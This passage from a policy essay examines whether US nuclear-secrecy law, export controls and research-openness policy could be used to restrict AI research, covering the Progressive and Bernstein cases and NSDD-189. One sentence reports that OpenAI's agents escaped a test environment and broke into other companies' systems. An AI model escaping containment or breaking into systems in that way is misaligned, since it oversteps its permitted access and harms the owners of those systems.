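The Act forbids people to pass Restricted Data to anyone not authorised to have it, though it does not forbid discovering such data. Quist points out that a discoverer without a clearance might not be allowed to keep her own result. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign country can be imprisoned for life; until 1969 the maximum penalty was death. A person who only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used in this way faces up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine, according to FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*. FindLaw also sets out a separate offence for present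 and former government employees, contractors, licensees and their staff who knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, whatever they expect that person to do with it.

In 1998 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's powers, made the rule for private discoveries milder in practice. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary must now decide personally and in writing that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for information about separating isotopes with lasers. This requirement fits awkwardly with the born-secret doctrine, under which the information is supposedly secret before the Secretary decides.

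The 1946 Act allowed the commission to release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security. Since 1954 the test has been whether publication would pose an "undue risk", which lets officials weigh benefits against dangers. govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* shows that the Defense Department shares the decision when data mainly concerns the military use of weapons. The President decides only if the two agencies disagree. This is why security experts told The Japan Times (2023) that Donald Trump, even as president, could not have declassified on his own a nuclear document in his criminal indictment.

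Release has been slow. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Look Back at Secrecy Reform*, the department carried out its first fundamental review of nuclear classification policy in 1992, 46 years after the first Act. The Openness Initiative followed from 1993 to 1997. The reviewer in Secrecy News (2021), who witnessed some of the initiative, considers it the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report.

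For decades the government relied on people to comply with its requests without a court order. In March 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on uranium centrifuges at the commission's request. Wellerstein writes that officials generally avoided testing the born-secret doctrine in court against private citizens. Prosecutors did not need the doctrine to convict spies such as Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, because the Espionage Act was enough.

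### The *Progressive* case

The law was tested once, in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer and anti-nuclear campaigner, had used unclassified sources to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print it. Officials offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data. The editors refused, and the government sued.

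The government's legal theory was new. Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979), while the case was under way, that the government had to show only that the article met the definition of Restricted Data and that the publishers had the knowledge the Act required. It did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

On 9 March Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred publication. His later opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), sets out the arguments. The magazine's lawyers said that any diligent reader could find the information and that other countries had it or could get it. The government replied that the core of the article had never appeared in print, and that even public facts could become dangerous when combined. Bethe, whose own article the commission had cut in 1950, gave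 evidence for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the manuscript.

Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid false leads. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Those papers described events at least three years old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute forbade their publication. Warren found that the Atomic Energy Act did forbid publishing the hydrogen bomb article, and that the Act was neither vague nor too broad.

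The judge based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would infringe the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it might help to bring about "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had given in 1931 as an example of what a government might stop. Papers Past's *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* reports that he granted a preliminary injunction after a last plea for voluntary censorship failed.

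The trouble with this reasoning is that it lets a large enough harm outweigh free speech, however unlikely the harm is. A judge who applied it consistently could stop a great deal of science. This reasoning is also the most favourable to anyone who wants to restrict AI research because of a small risk of extinction.

The government's case weakened on appeal. By Wellerstein's account, its lawyers struggled to connect drawings of a general concept to any particular future harm. Morland's side showed convincingly that he had worked from unclassified material, and the government itself accidentally released secrets. The appeal judges seemed inclined to think the born-secret provision might be unconstitutional. Then the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. The decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals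 for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, is a single word, "DISMISSED". The magazine published the article in November.

The case therefore created very little law. One trial judge found, at a preliminary stage, that the government was likely to win. No higher court reviewed that finding, and a district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the opinion continues to provide precedent for classification decisions, but this is true only in that a later judge may find it persuasive. No court has struck down the born-secret provision or upheld it on appeal.

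Trying to censor the article may have done more harm than publishing it would have. Wellerstein notes that Morland's account is now what people usually find when they look up how a hydrogen bomb works, and that the government had in effect vouched for it by trying to stop it.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, ask whether Congress could treat AI research in the same way. Under their scheme, certain agencies could classify AI research, including work done outside government, and publishing it would carry penalties like those for publishing other secrets. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI (Barnett and Scher). They call research classification a "sound" policy, although they do not recommend making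 it a priority. Because they would like the policy to succeed, the legal obstacles they report deserve more weight.

Mark and Scher begin with the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech. Courts have long held that it protects academic freedom, so it would protect AI research at a university. It would probably protect company research too, though perhaps less strongly. A law against publishing research would be a prior restraint, a government order or rule that stops speech before publication. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, which simply prohibits the speech, from an "administrative" one, such as a licensing system. Courts presume that the classic kind is unconstitutional. To defend it, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

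Mark and Scher treat this as the settled test. Warren described it only as the test that two Justices had proposed in the Pentagon Papers case, so a future Supreme Court has some room to choose another. Under any similar test, the government would need strong evidence about the particular result it wanted to suppress. The destructive power of hydrogen bombs was well known in 1979, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. They added that no clear precedent allowed a prior restraint on the basis of speculative risks, even existential ones. Since then, OpenAI's agents have escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. A government lawyer could cite this as evidence that AI systems can do harm, but it would not prove that publishing a particular paper on training methods would cause harm.

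Classifying a research result does not by itself prevent its publication. Newspapers printed the Pentagon Papers although the study was classified, and the government had to ask a court to stop them. The government could instead prosecute a researcher after publication, but by then the method would be public. Mark and Scher also note that officials often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence may reveal more secrets.

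The second obstacle is that no federal agency has the power to classify privately produced AI research. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. In 2024 it ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The President could try to use the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence, and restricting a scientific paper would not do that. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law.

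An agency with that power would also need to keep its rules up to date. Normally, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to waive much of this procedure, and existing exceptions for military and foreign affairs might also apply. But researchers would then lose their chance to object that a definition covers harmless work.

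Licensing the release of models would be legally easier, in their view. A licensing system can survive a legal challenge if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a rule that the government must justify each refusal. Such a system would apply to a university that wanted to release a powerful model, but it would do little to restrict the publication of a paper.

Wellerstein's work gives reasons to doubt the nuclear precedent the proposal depends on. Mark and Scher call the Atomic Energy Act a ready model and suggest that born secrecy may have helped keep nuclear weapons from terrorists. Wellerstein finds that the government has used the doctrine mainly to encourage voluntary compliance, and that nobody knows whether it is enforceable against private citizens. Uranium and plutonium are also very hard to get, which explains why terrorists have not built nuclear bombs at least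 as well as secrecy does.

Mark and Scher also expect sensitive AI research to count as National Defense Information, which they say includes all classified information. They cite Wellerstein for this, but he describes the category as covering nearly every secret except Restricted Data. The mistake matters for universities because presidential orders on ordinary secrets do not normally cover a result that a professor obtained without government money or data. To restrict such results, Congress would have to create a new category like Restricted Data, which would raise the same constitutional doubts.

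### *Bernstein* and the status of code

Researchers can release a method as a paper, code or the weights of a trained model, and the First Amendment may protect these to different degrees. The main case on code began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. (Mark and Scher wrongly describe it as a tool for finding security flaws.) At the time, American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish his work internationally. In *Bernstein v. Department of State* he argued that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm" or discuss it at conferences.

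In *Bernstein*, a federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is a form of speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in 1999. The majority confined its decision to source code and emphasised that much software is not expressive. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its export rules in 2000, and the case ended without a decision from the larger panel or the Supreme Court. The appeal ruling is therefore not binding precedent, although people often cite *Bernstein* as having established that code is speech.

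Other appeal courts have since agreed that source code can be protected speech, but have allowed governments to regulate what it does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should still consider its function. The following year the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A university group that published code for training an AI model would therefore have a good claim to protection, but could still lose if a court thought the government was regulating the code's function rather than its ideas.

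Mark and Scher apply this reasoning to AI. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them in readable languages such as Python, teach them in graduate courses and discuss them with colleagues. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because both give instructions to a machine. They read the Ninth Circuit as refusing to protect object code. The ruling is weak authority for this, because the judges ruled only on source code and later withdrew the ruling.

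Mark and Scher's argument about weights also has a factual weakness. Nobody discusses individual weights, but researchers publish weights so that others can check a result or study how a model works, and a court might regard that as academic communication. Mark and Scher also mention the objection that a language model's function is to produce expression, which makes function and expression hard to separate.

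If their distinction survives, the law would be least able to restrict published papers, the form in which university research spreads most widely.

### A student who cuts training compute tenfold

Suppose Congress uses the Atomic Energy Act as a model and imposes secrecy on "all data" about methods that greatly reduce the compute needed to train frontier AI. A doctoral student tries a new method on a small model and reaches the usual score with a tenth of the operations. If the saving also held for large models, a campus laboratory with 300 chips could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half years instead of 26. The Horizon supercomputer in Texas could do it in about a month. Both runs would take 10²⁵ operations, so state laws with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not apply. A government worried about powerful models would have good reason to want this method kept secret.

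On the day of the experiment, nobody, including the student, would know that the result was secret. She could have made a mistake in her code, or the compute saving could disappear in larger models, as often happens. She would normally find out by showing the work to her adviser and borrowing more chips. If the law covered every attempt to save compute, her failures from the previous year would be secret too. If it covered only methods that work at the largest scale, nobody could tell whether it applied until someone paid for a very large training run.

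If the new law had the same offences as the nuclear one, telling her adviser in private would be a crime only if she intended the information to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe that it would. She would probably be safe if her adviser kept the matter to himself, but less safe if he wanted to present it to a research group whose members were about to return to laboratories abroad.

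A student's legal risk could be greater if she is paid by a university with a federal contract, because she might then count as a contractor's employee. As one, she would break the law by telling any unauthorised person about her method if she knew or had reason to believe that it was secret. Her adviser would probably have no clearance and so be unauthorised. Reading the law would increase her risk, because it would give her reason to believe that the law covered her work.

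Congress could instead copy the Energy Department's 1998 rule and require a senior official to decide in writing whether to classify a result. A doctoral student could then speak freely about her work until a letter arrived. But officials could write to her only if they had heard about her method, and by then it might be in her group's shared code, in messages to co-authors and in the records of an AI agent that had helped run the experiments. Once the letter came, she could not use the result in an ordinary thesis, and few students have a colleague like Oppenheimer, who vouched for David Bohm's secret doctoral work.

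If a researcher decided to publish a training method despite the government's objection, the government would have to ask a judge for an injunction. It could easily show that the method made training cheaper. To show direct and immediate harm, it would have to argue that another developer would adopt the method, use it to train a dangerous model it could not otherwise afford, and cause a disaster with that model. The government's lawyers had difficulty with a similar argument in 1979, when they tried to block an article about the hydrogen bomb. Rival laboratories would also learn from the lawsuit that the method was worth trying.

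### Where a legal boundary could run

Restricted Data covers three subjects, all physical: weapons, the materials in them and the energy those materials release. A reader can usually tell whether a paper is about enriching uranium. The boundary has still caused disputes, for example over private fusion research around 1970, and Congress drew it clearly only by abandoning the distinction between basic science and technology. Making a whole field secret was practical in 1946 because most of its leading scientists had worked under secrecy rules during the war, but in 1954 Congress had to loosen the system so that companies could build nuclear power stations.

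Machine learning has no such list of subjects. A law on "all data concerning the training of AI models" would cover textbooks, undergraduate exercises and the software behind medical scans. Lawmakers could narrow it, but each way of doing so has a serious drawback. A limit based on computing power would miss new algorithms, which take little computing to develop. A limit based on the saving achieved would leave researchers in the student's position. An agency could list forbidden methods, but publishing the list would show foreign laboratories what to study, and keeping it secret would leave researchers unable to know what to avoid.

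Secrecy also causes less delay in AI. A country that lacked one idea about the hydrogen bomb could lose years, but an AI developer who cannot read about one way to save compute can look for another, or hire someone who already knows the method. Mark and Scher accept that the barriers to developing AI are much lower than those to building nuclear weapons, and that secrecy would be very hard to monitor. They see this as an argument for a robust classification scheme, but it is at least as good a reason to expect such a scheme to fail.

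Existing law already covers one kind of AI result. If a model at a university produced a workable design for a nuclear weapon, the design would be Restricted Data, because the Act covers all data on the subject, however produced. Applying the Act would not require a definition of dangerous AI. Congress could write a similar rule for another narrow subject, such as the design of chemical weapons, more easily than it could write one for training methods. The student could still legally publish the tenfold saving, even though it would make every kind of model cheaper to train, including those that could help to design such weapons.

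## The policy of leaving unclassified university research open

Most university research falls outside the three nuclear subjects in the Atomic Energy Act. When the government funds such research, American policy since 1985 has been that an agency either classifies it or leaves the researchers free to publish. The policy grew out of a dispute over whether open laboratories were helping the Soviet Union, and one of the earliest quarrels was about computer science.

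### Academic cryptography

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described how two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT soon found a practical method, now called RSA. The receiver picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a private power, 7, divides by 33 and gets the original number, 4, as the remainder. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the 7, but factoring takes impractically long when the primes have hundreds of digits.

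The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had faced little academic competition until then. Like FlashAttention, RSA encryption needed only a computer, so the agency had no physical material to guard.

Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes a 1977 symposium of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that included several papers on new encryption methods. Before the symposium, a member named Joseph Meyer warned in a letter that the authors and the institute could face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The institute went ahead, though faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. The NSA's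 director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt at suppression and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

The government did issue secrecy orders on two inventions. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through a foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. Six months later the Patent Office told him that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. It gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October. The law allowed such orders only on inventions submitted for patents, so the government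 could not use it against someone who simply published a paper.

The NSA could also influence research through grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had agreed in 1977 to let it comment on cryptography proposals, though the NSF kept the final decision. In 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the likely results of proposals by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men talk to the NSA about funding. The NSF funded both, but Adleman's award letter required him to report any result that might need classification and to withhold it for up to sixty days while officials decided. MIT, where Rivest worked, rejected that wording. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF agreed on different terms.

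Meanwhile the American Council on Education had set up the nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would promptly return them with any requests for changes or delay. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser, but authors and journals could ignore the result.

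Davida was the only member to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

By 1982, when Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It found implications for national security in two, and in both cases everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so a large share of its researchers probably took part. But the agency had not yet badly wanted to stop a paper whose author was determined to publish. It worried that a "blockbuster" might slip through, especially since journals and their referees received each manuscript as early as the NSA did.

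Wallerstein attributes much of the system's success to the small size of the cryptography field, which had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. They dealt with a single agency, the NSA, which used cryptography itself and seldom found a problem. AI research has thousands of authors, and no agency knows more about training methods than the companies do. The NSA could also check whether it was able to break a cipher, but reviewers of AI papers have no comparable test.

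### The Corson panel

In 1982 the Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of controls on scientific communication. The panel had to work out how the government could keep militarily useful knowledge from the Soviet Union without damaging the research that American strength depended on. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is usually called the Corson report, after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell.

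The panel received secret briefings from the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and six members, including James Killian, saw more sensitive material. Intelligence officials told Congress that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 per cent of the militarily significant technology that the Soviet Union acquired. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations. Scientists and students accounted for "a small percentage". In microelectronics, the Soviet bloc had acquired hundreds of pieces of Western equipment, including furnaces, crystal pullers and machines for testing chips.

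The campus cases were mostly minor. Some visitors studied subjects outside their agreed field, spent suspiciously long in the library or tried to evade travel restrictions. One or two took part in clearly illegal intelligence work. The panel found no specific evidence that information from American universities had damaged national security.

The National Academies also acknowledged that this evidence was weak and open to different interpretations. The interagency committee studying the problem was assigned the task only in late 1981. To prove that a leak did harm, an analyst would have to trace the information from an American laboratory to a Soviet design office and then into a better weapon, which is hard to do even within one country. The negative finding is therefore good evidence that campuses mattered less than stolen and purchased equipment, but much weaker evidence that they did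 not matter at all.

The panel was more concerned about know-how than about papers. A paper on semiconductor physics rarely enables anyone to manufacture a chip, because manufacturing requires a long series of practical steps that people learn by working beside someone who has mastered them. A foreign visitor who spent a year in a microelectronics laboratory could take that knowledge home.

The panel concluded that the vast majority of university research, basic or applied, should be free of any limits on access or communication. Where government-supported work would demonstrably lead to military products within a short time, officials should consider classifying it. Between the two lay a small grey area, where limited restrictions might be justified if a technology met all four of these criteria:

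- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves techniques of process or production.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or any other friendly country that could supply it has equally secure controls.

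Even then, the panel would limit the government to two kinds of written agreement. One could bar citizens of designated countries from taking part in a project the government supported, but not from entering buildings or taking courses. The other could require authors to send certain manuscripts to the funding agency when they sent them to a publisher, and the agency would have sixty days to ask for changes. The university would keep the right to publish, though the government could still classify work it had paid for. The panel wanted officials to keep a regular count of these restrictions so that someone would notice if the grey area grew.

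FlashAttention would probably meet the panel's first two criteria, since developers adopted it quickly and it is a technique for producing models. It would not meet the fourth, because researchers in China and elsewhere publish comparable work, so it would have stayed completely open.

The National Academies panel argued that the country should seek "security by accomplishment" rather than security by secrecy. It expected American industry to apply new science faster than its rivals, even if those rivals read the same journals. It used the atomic bomb as an example of how little secrecy can do in the long run. Even without Klaus Fuchs and the other spies, the panel argued, the bombing of Japan would have revealed the most important fact about the weapon, that it worked, to every competent physicist.

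### National Security Decision Directive 189

President Reagan responded on 21 September 1985 with the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, known as NSDD-189. It applies to federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development, design and production, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

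The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government is to classify the research. An agency must decide whether to classify a project before funding it, and must review its grants periodically afterwards. It may not otherwise restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

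NSDD-189 left out the Corson panel's grey area between classified and open research. The panel would have let an agency write a sixty-day review into a contract for unclassified research, but under the directive the agency has to classify the work, find a statute that allows the restriction, or leave the researchers alone. This rule is easier to understand than the panel's four criteria, and it removed a middle category that officials might have gradually enlarged.

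The panel had advised the government not to use export regulations to deal with grey areas in university research that it funded, but the directive's exception for statutes left those regulations available because they rest on statutes. An abstract of *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls the exception a loophole. It reports that the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive stressed agencies' power to control unclassified information under such laws and did not mention the need for openness. Scientists' first reaction was warmer. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, published in AIP's magazine *Physics Today*, welcomed a policy that the scientific community had "fought hard for", but warned that the policy would have to be judged by its results.

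NSDD-189 binds federal agencies. It does not require a professor to publish, and it does not stop a university from reviewing its own projects or turning down a grant.

### An AI project under the export rules

Researchers encounter the policy mainly through the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on dual-use goods and information. These rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in an American laboratory legally counts as an export, called a "deemed export."

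The regulations exempt technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that researchers keep the exemption as long as they accept no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. They can then generally work even with citizens of countries the government considers a concern. The exemption applies regardless of who funds the research, but it covers only what the research produces, so a laboratory still needs a licence to ship an advanced chip to China.

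Suppose a university group that includes a Chinese doctoral student finds a new training method and uses it to train a small language model.

Once a university group posts a paper for anyone to read, the paper counts as published, and the export rules no longer apply to its contents. The group can also discuss the draft with colleagues abroad while preparing it. A company that sponsors the work may check the draft for its own trade secrets or patentable ideas, but if it can forbid publication for other reasons, the group may lose its exemption from the export rules.

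The regulations also do not cover code that the group releases to the public without restrictions. Whether the First Amendment protects code, the issue in *Bernstein*, is a separate question.

The rules for model weights have been less settled. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department created the first export control aimed directly at them. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted weights that their developers had published. The rule would hardly have affected universities, which seldom have enough chips to train a model that large and could have avoided the control by publishing the weights. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were to take effect, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials in the Trump administration said the rule would have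 stifled innovation and burdened companies.

The control exempted published weights, so it applied to a developer who kept a powerful model private but not to one who gave it away. This was awkward for anyone worried about misuse, but it had a practical reason, since a licence cannot keep a file from foreign users when anyone can download it. However, a group that shares its weights only with approved researchers, or forbids recipients to pass them on, may not have "published" them in the legal sense.

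The same problem arises with the unpublished method. While the group intends to publish, the student can learn everything about it. If the group decides the method is too dangerous to release, the exemption ends, and teaching it to the student could be a deemed export. Whether she would need a licence depends on the technology, her nationality, her affiliations and what she would do with it. At present she probably would not, because the control lists concentrate on hardware and do not single out general training methods. If the government added such methods, a group that withheld dangerous methods would have more legal trouble than one that published everything immediately.

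Breit's practice of circulating withheld papers among trusted readers would then run into the same trouble if any of the readers were foreign nationals.

### The directive in 2025 and 2026

NSDD-189 is still in force; Mayer Brown called it "still-current" in March 2026. Shea's 2003 report for Congress, *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, described classification as the federal method of limiting the spread of fundamental research. Agencies have nevertheless added conditions to their university funding, mostly concerning the foreign institutions that researchers work with.

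The 2026 defence act extended a limit on funding researchers who receive support from listed foreign institutions, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy for fundamental research went further and prohibited collaboration with any entity on a US government restricted list. The House Select Committee on China welcomed the ban in *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026). By October the Pentagon had ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money, according to Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026).

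In July, the NSF announced a similar ban to replace case-by-case approval (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). It has since dropped some of its most controversial proposals, but research organisations still object that the remaining ones would discourage useful collaborations (McKenzie, 2026, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*). A bill introduced in May would write such bans into law and extend them across the government. It would bar researchers at federally funded institutions from writing papers, sharing data or exchanging staff with listed entities (Newswav, *US lawmakers push bill to block China from accessing American research*).

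A ban on collaborators restricts how researchers conduct unclassified work, so it is hard to reconcile with NSDD-189 unless a statute authorises it. The defence act authorises part of the Pentagon's policy, and passing the bill would remove much of the doubt about the rest. The directive would then be formally unchanged but would cover less and less.

These measures would stop a professor from developing a harmless algorithm with someone at a listed Chinese university, but not from publishing a dangerous one with a colleague at their own university. A policy proposal from the Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that the 2021 presidential memorandum behind many of the current rules protects government money from certain people but does not protect ideas. It recommends focusing on risky technologies instead.

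Two proposals came closer to looking at the research itself. Congress considered requiring universities to track people who had worked on Pentagon projects related to export-controlled dual-use items, even after they left, but did not enact the requirement. Under TRUST, a pilot scheme in the NSF's draft guide, proposals that the NSF might have returned unread because of security concerns would go through a process to reduce the risk, according to the University of Michigan's *NSF releases request for information regarding proposal and award policies and procedures*. That would be a form of review for unclassified work, though the concerns are about national security and need not include misuse by anyone else.

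The White House has not proposed closing university AI research. Its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, makes AI and autonomy a priority and calls for protection against foreign theft without "unduly slowing the pace of innovation". Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the strategy's list of critical technologies has no separate entry for open-weight AI.

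### Mistakes, leaks and dangerous open work

The best argument for the policy is that it lets outsiders examine research and find mistakes. In cryptography, for example, Hellman and Ralph Merkle published a second kind of public-key system in 1978, based on the difficulty of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Shamir published a way to break it in 1982. If the designers had worked in secret, someone might have relied on the system for years while a foreign agency read the messages. Similarly, other groups will discover sooner that a new AI training method does not work if they have the code.

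The Corson panel's finding that campuses leaked little also supports openness, but it does not transfer well to AI. The panel was asking about losses to one adversary, mostly of military technology that the United States was trying to keep, whereas published AI methods are given to everybody. The panel's distinction between papers and know-how has also weakened, because a good code release contains most of the steps for using a method like FlashAttention, while chip-making in 1982 relied on furnace skills that could not be downloaded. Foreign laboratories therefore get more from an open AI paper than the panel assumed they would from a semiconductor paper. American laboratories benefit in the same way from papers published in China, which is why closing American campuses alone would be harmful.

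The strongest objection to the policy is that it has no category for research that is unclassified but dangerous. Suppose a group with an NSF grant finds a cheap way to make small open models much better at breaking into computer systems. The NSF cannot classify the result itself and would have to refer it to another agency. If that agency classified it, the project probably could not continue on campus. If the agency did not, no federal funder could require even a short delay in publication to warn software companies, unless a statute allowed it.

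Reviving the Corson panel's grey area would not solve this problem. Its criteria protected an American lead over the Soviet Union, so they would leave research unrestricted if other countries could do it too. If criminals could use a method, keeping it secret would probably achieve less when it is already available abroad, but the method could still do harm.

Supporters of NSDD-189 can reply that the gap is deliberate. Officials who can restrict research without classifying it have less reason to justify their decisions, as Davida's secrecy order, which came with no explanation and no appeal, illustrates. This is a serious argument against giving agencies a vague power over publication, but a much weaker one against asking researchers to have a project reviewed before they begin, because a review need not end in a restriction. Federal funders later required such reviews for some life-sciences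 research, most of which was never classified.

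## Review of individual projects, from the Chicago reactor to the life sciences

Reviewers who look at a project before it starts can ask for changes while changes are still easy to make, and nobody has to keep the results secret. Two Manhattan Project decisions put other people at risk without requiring any outsider to agree.

### The reactor under Stagg Field

Arthur Compton meant to build the first reactor in the Argonne Forest, about 25 miles southwest of Chicago. Construction workers there went on strike, and by late October 1942 the buildings clearly would not be ready before the end of the year. Compton had predicted a chain reaction by 1 January. Enrico Fermi told him the experiment would be safe on campus, and Compton let him go ahead without informing Robert Hutchins, the university's president.

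The University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* quotes Compton's memoir, in which he defended his decision not to ask Hutchins, the university's president, for permission. Compton admitted that the rules required him to ask. But he wrote that Hutchins, a lawyer, was "in no position to make an independent judgment of the hazards involved". A president thinking of the university's welfare could only have refused, Compton argued, and "this answer would have been wrong".

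He also did not tell General Groves or the S-1 Executive Committee, which oversaw the research. The committee found out in mid-November, about when Fermi's crews began stacking graphite. According to Gosling, Groves and a group of scientists that included Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer then took several days to satisfy themselves that the pile posed little danger and would probably produce plutonium. So the reactor got a review of sorts, but it came late, and the reviewers badly wanted the reactor to work.

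The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* describes the safeguards. Cadmium rods absorbed neutrons to slow the reaction, and George Weil drew out the last rod by hand, a little at a time. Another rod would drop in automatically if the neutron count rose too high. Norman Hilberry stood on the balcony with an axe, ready to cut a rope that held up an emergency rod, and a squad waited on a platform to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. The reactor had no radiation shielding or cooling. Before lunch on 2 December, the automatic rod slammed in because somebody had set its trigger too low, which showed that the mechanism worked. In a recollection that Argonne reproduces, Hilberry said he had felt silly holding the axe because everyone knew the science was sound.

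The science was sound. The reactor's multiplication factor reached only 1.0006, so delayed neutrons kept the power rising slowly enough that it took minutes to double. Still, one success is weak evidence of how large the risk had been, since an experiment with a one in a hundred chance of disaster also goes well 99 times out of 100.

Compton's reasoning was weakest when he wrote about Hutchins, the university's president. If Hutchins could not judge the physics, Compton could have found a physicist with no stake in the result to advise him. Fermi knew more than anyone about whether the pile might run away, but that gave neither him nor Compton any special standing to decide whether a university should accept that risk on behalf of a large city.

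### The plutonium injections

In August 1944 a vial burst in the face of Don Mastick, a chemist at Los Alamos, and he swallowed some plutonium. Louis Hempelmann, the laboratory's health director, pumped his stomach but had no way to measure what remained in his body. Doctors knew that workers who had swallowed radium while painting watch dials had developed bone disease and cancer. They could estimate how much plutonium a worker had absorbed by testing urine, but first they needed to know what fraction of a dose the body excretes.

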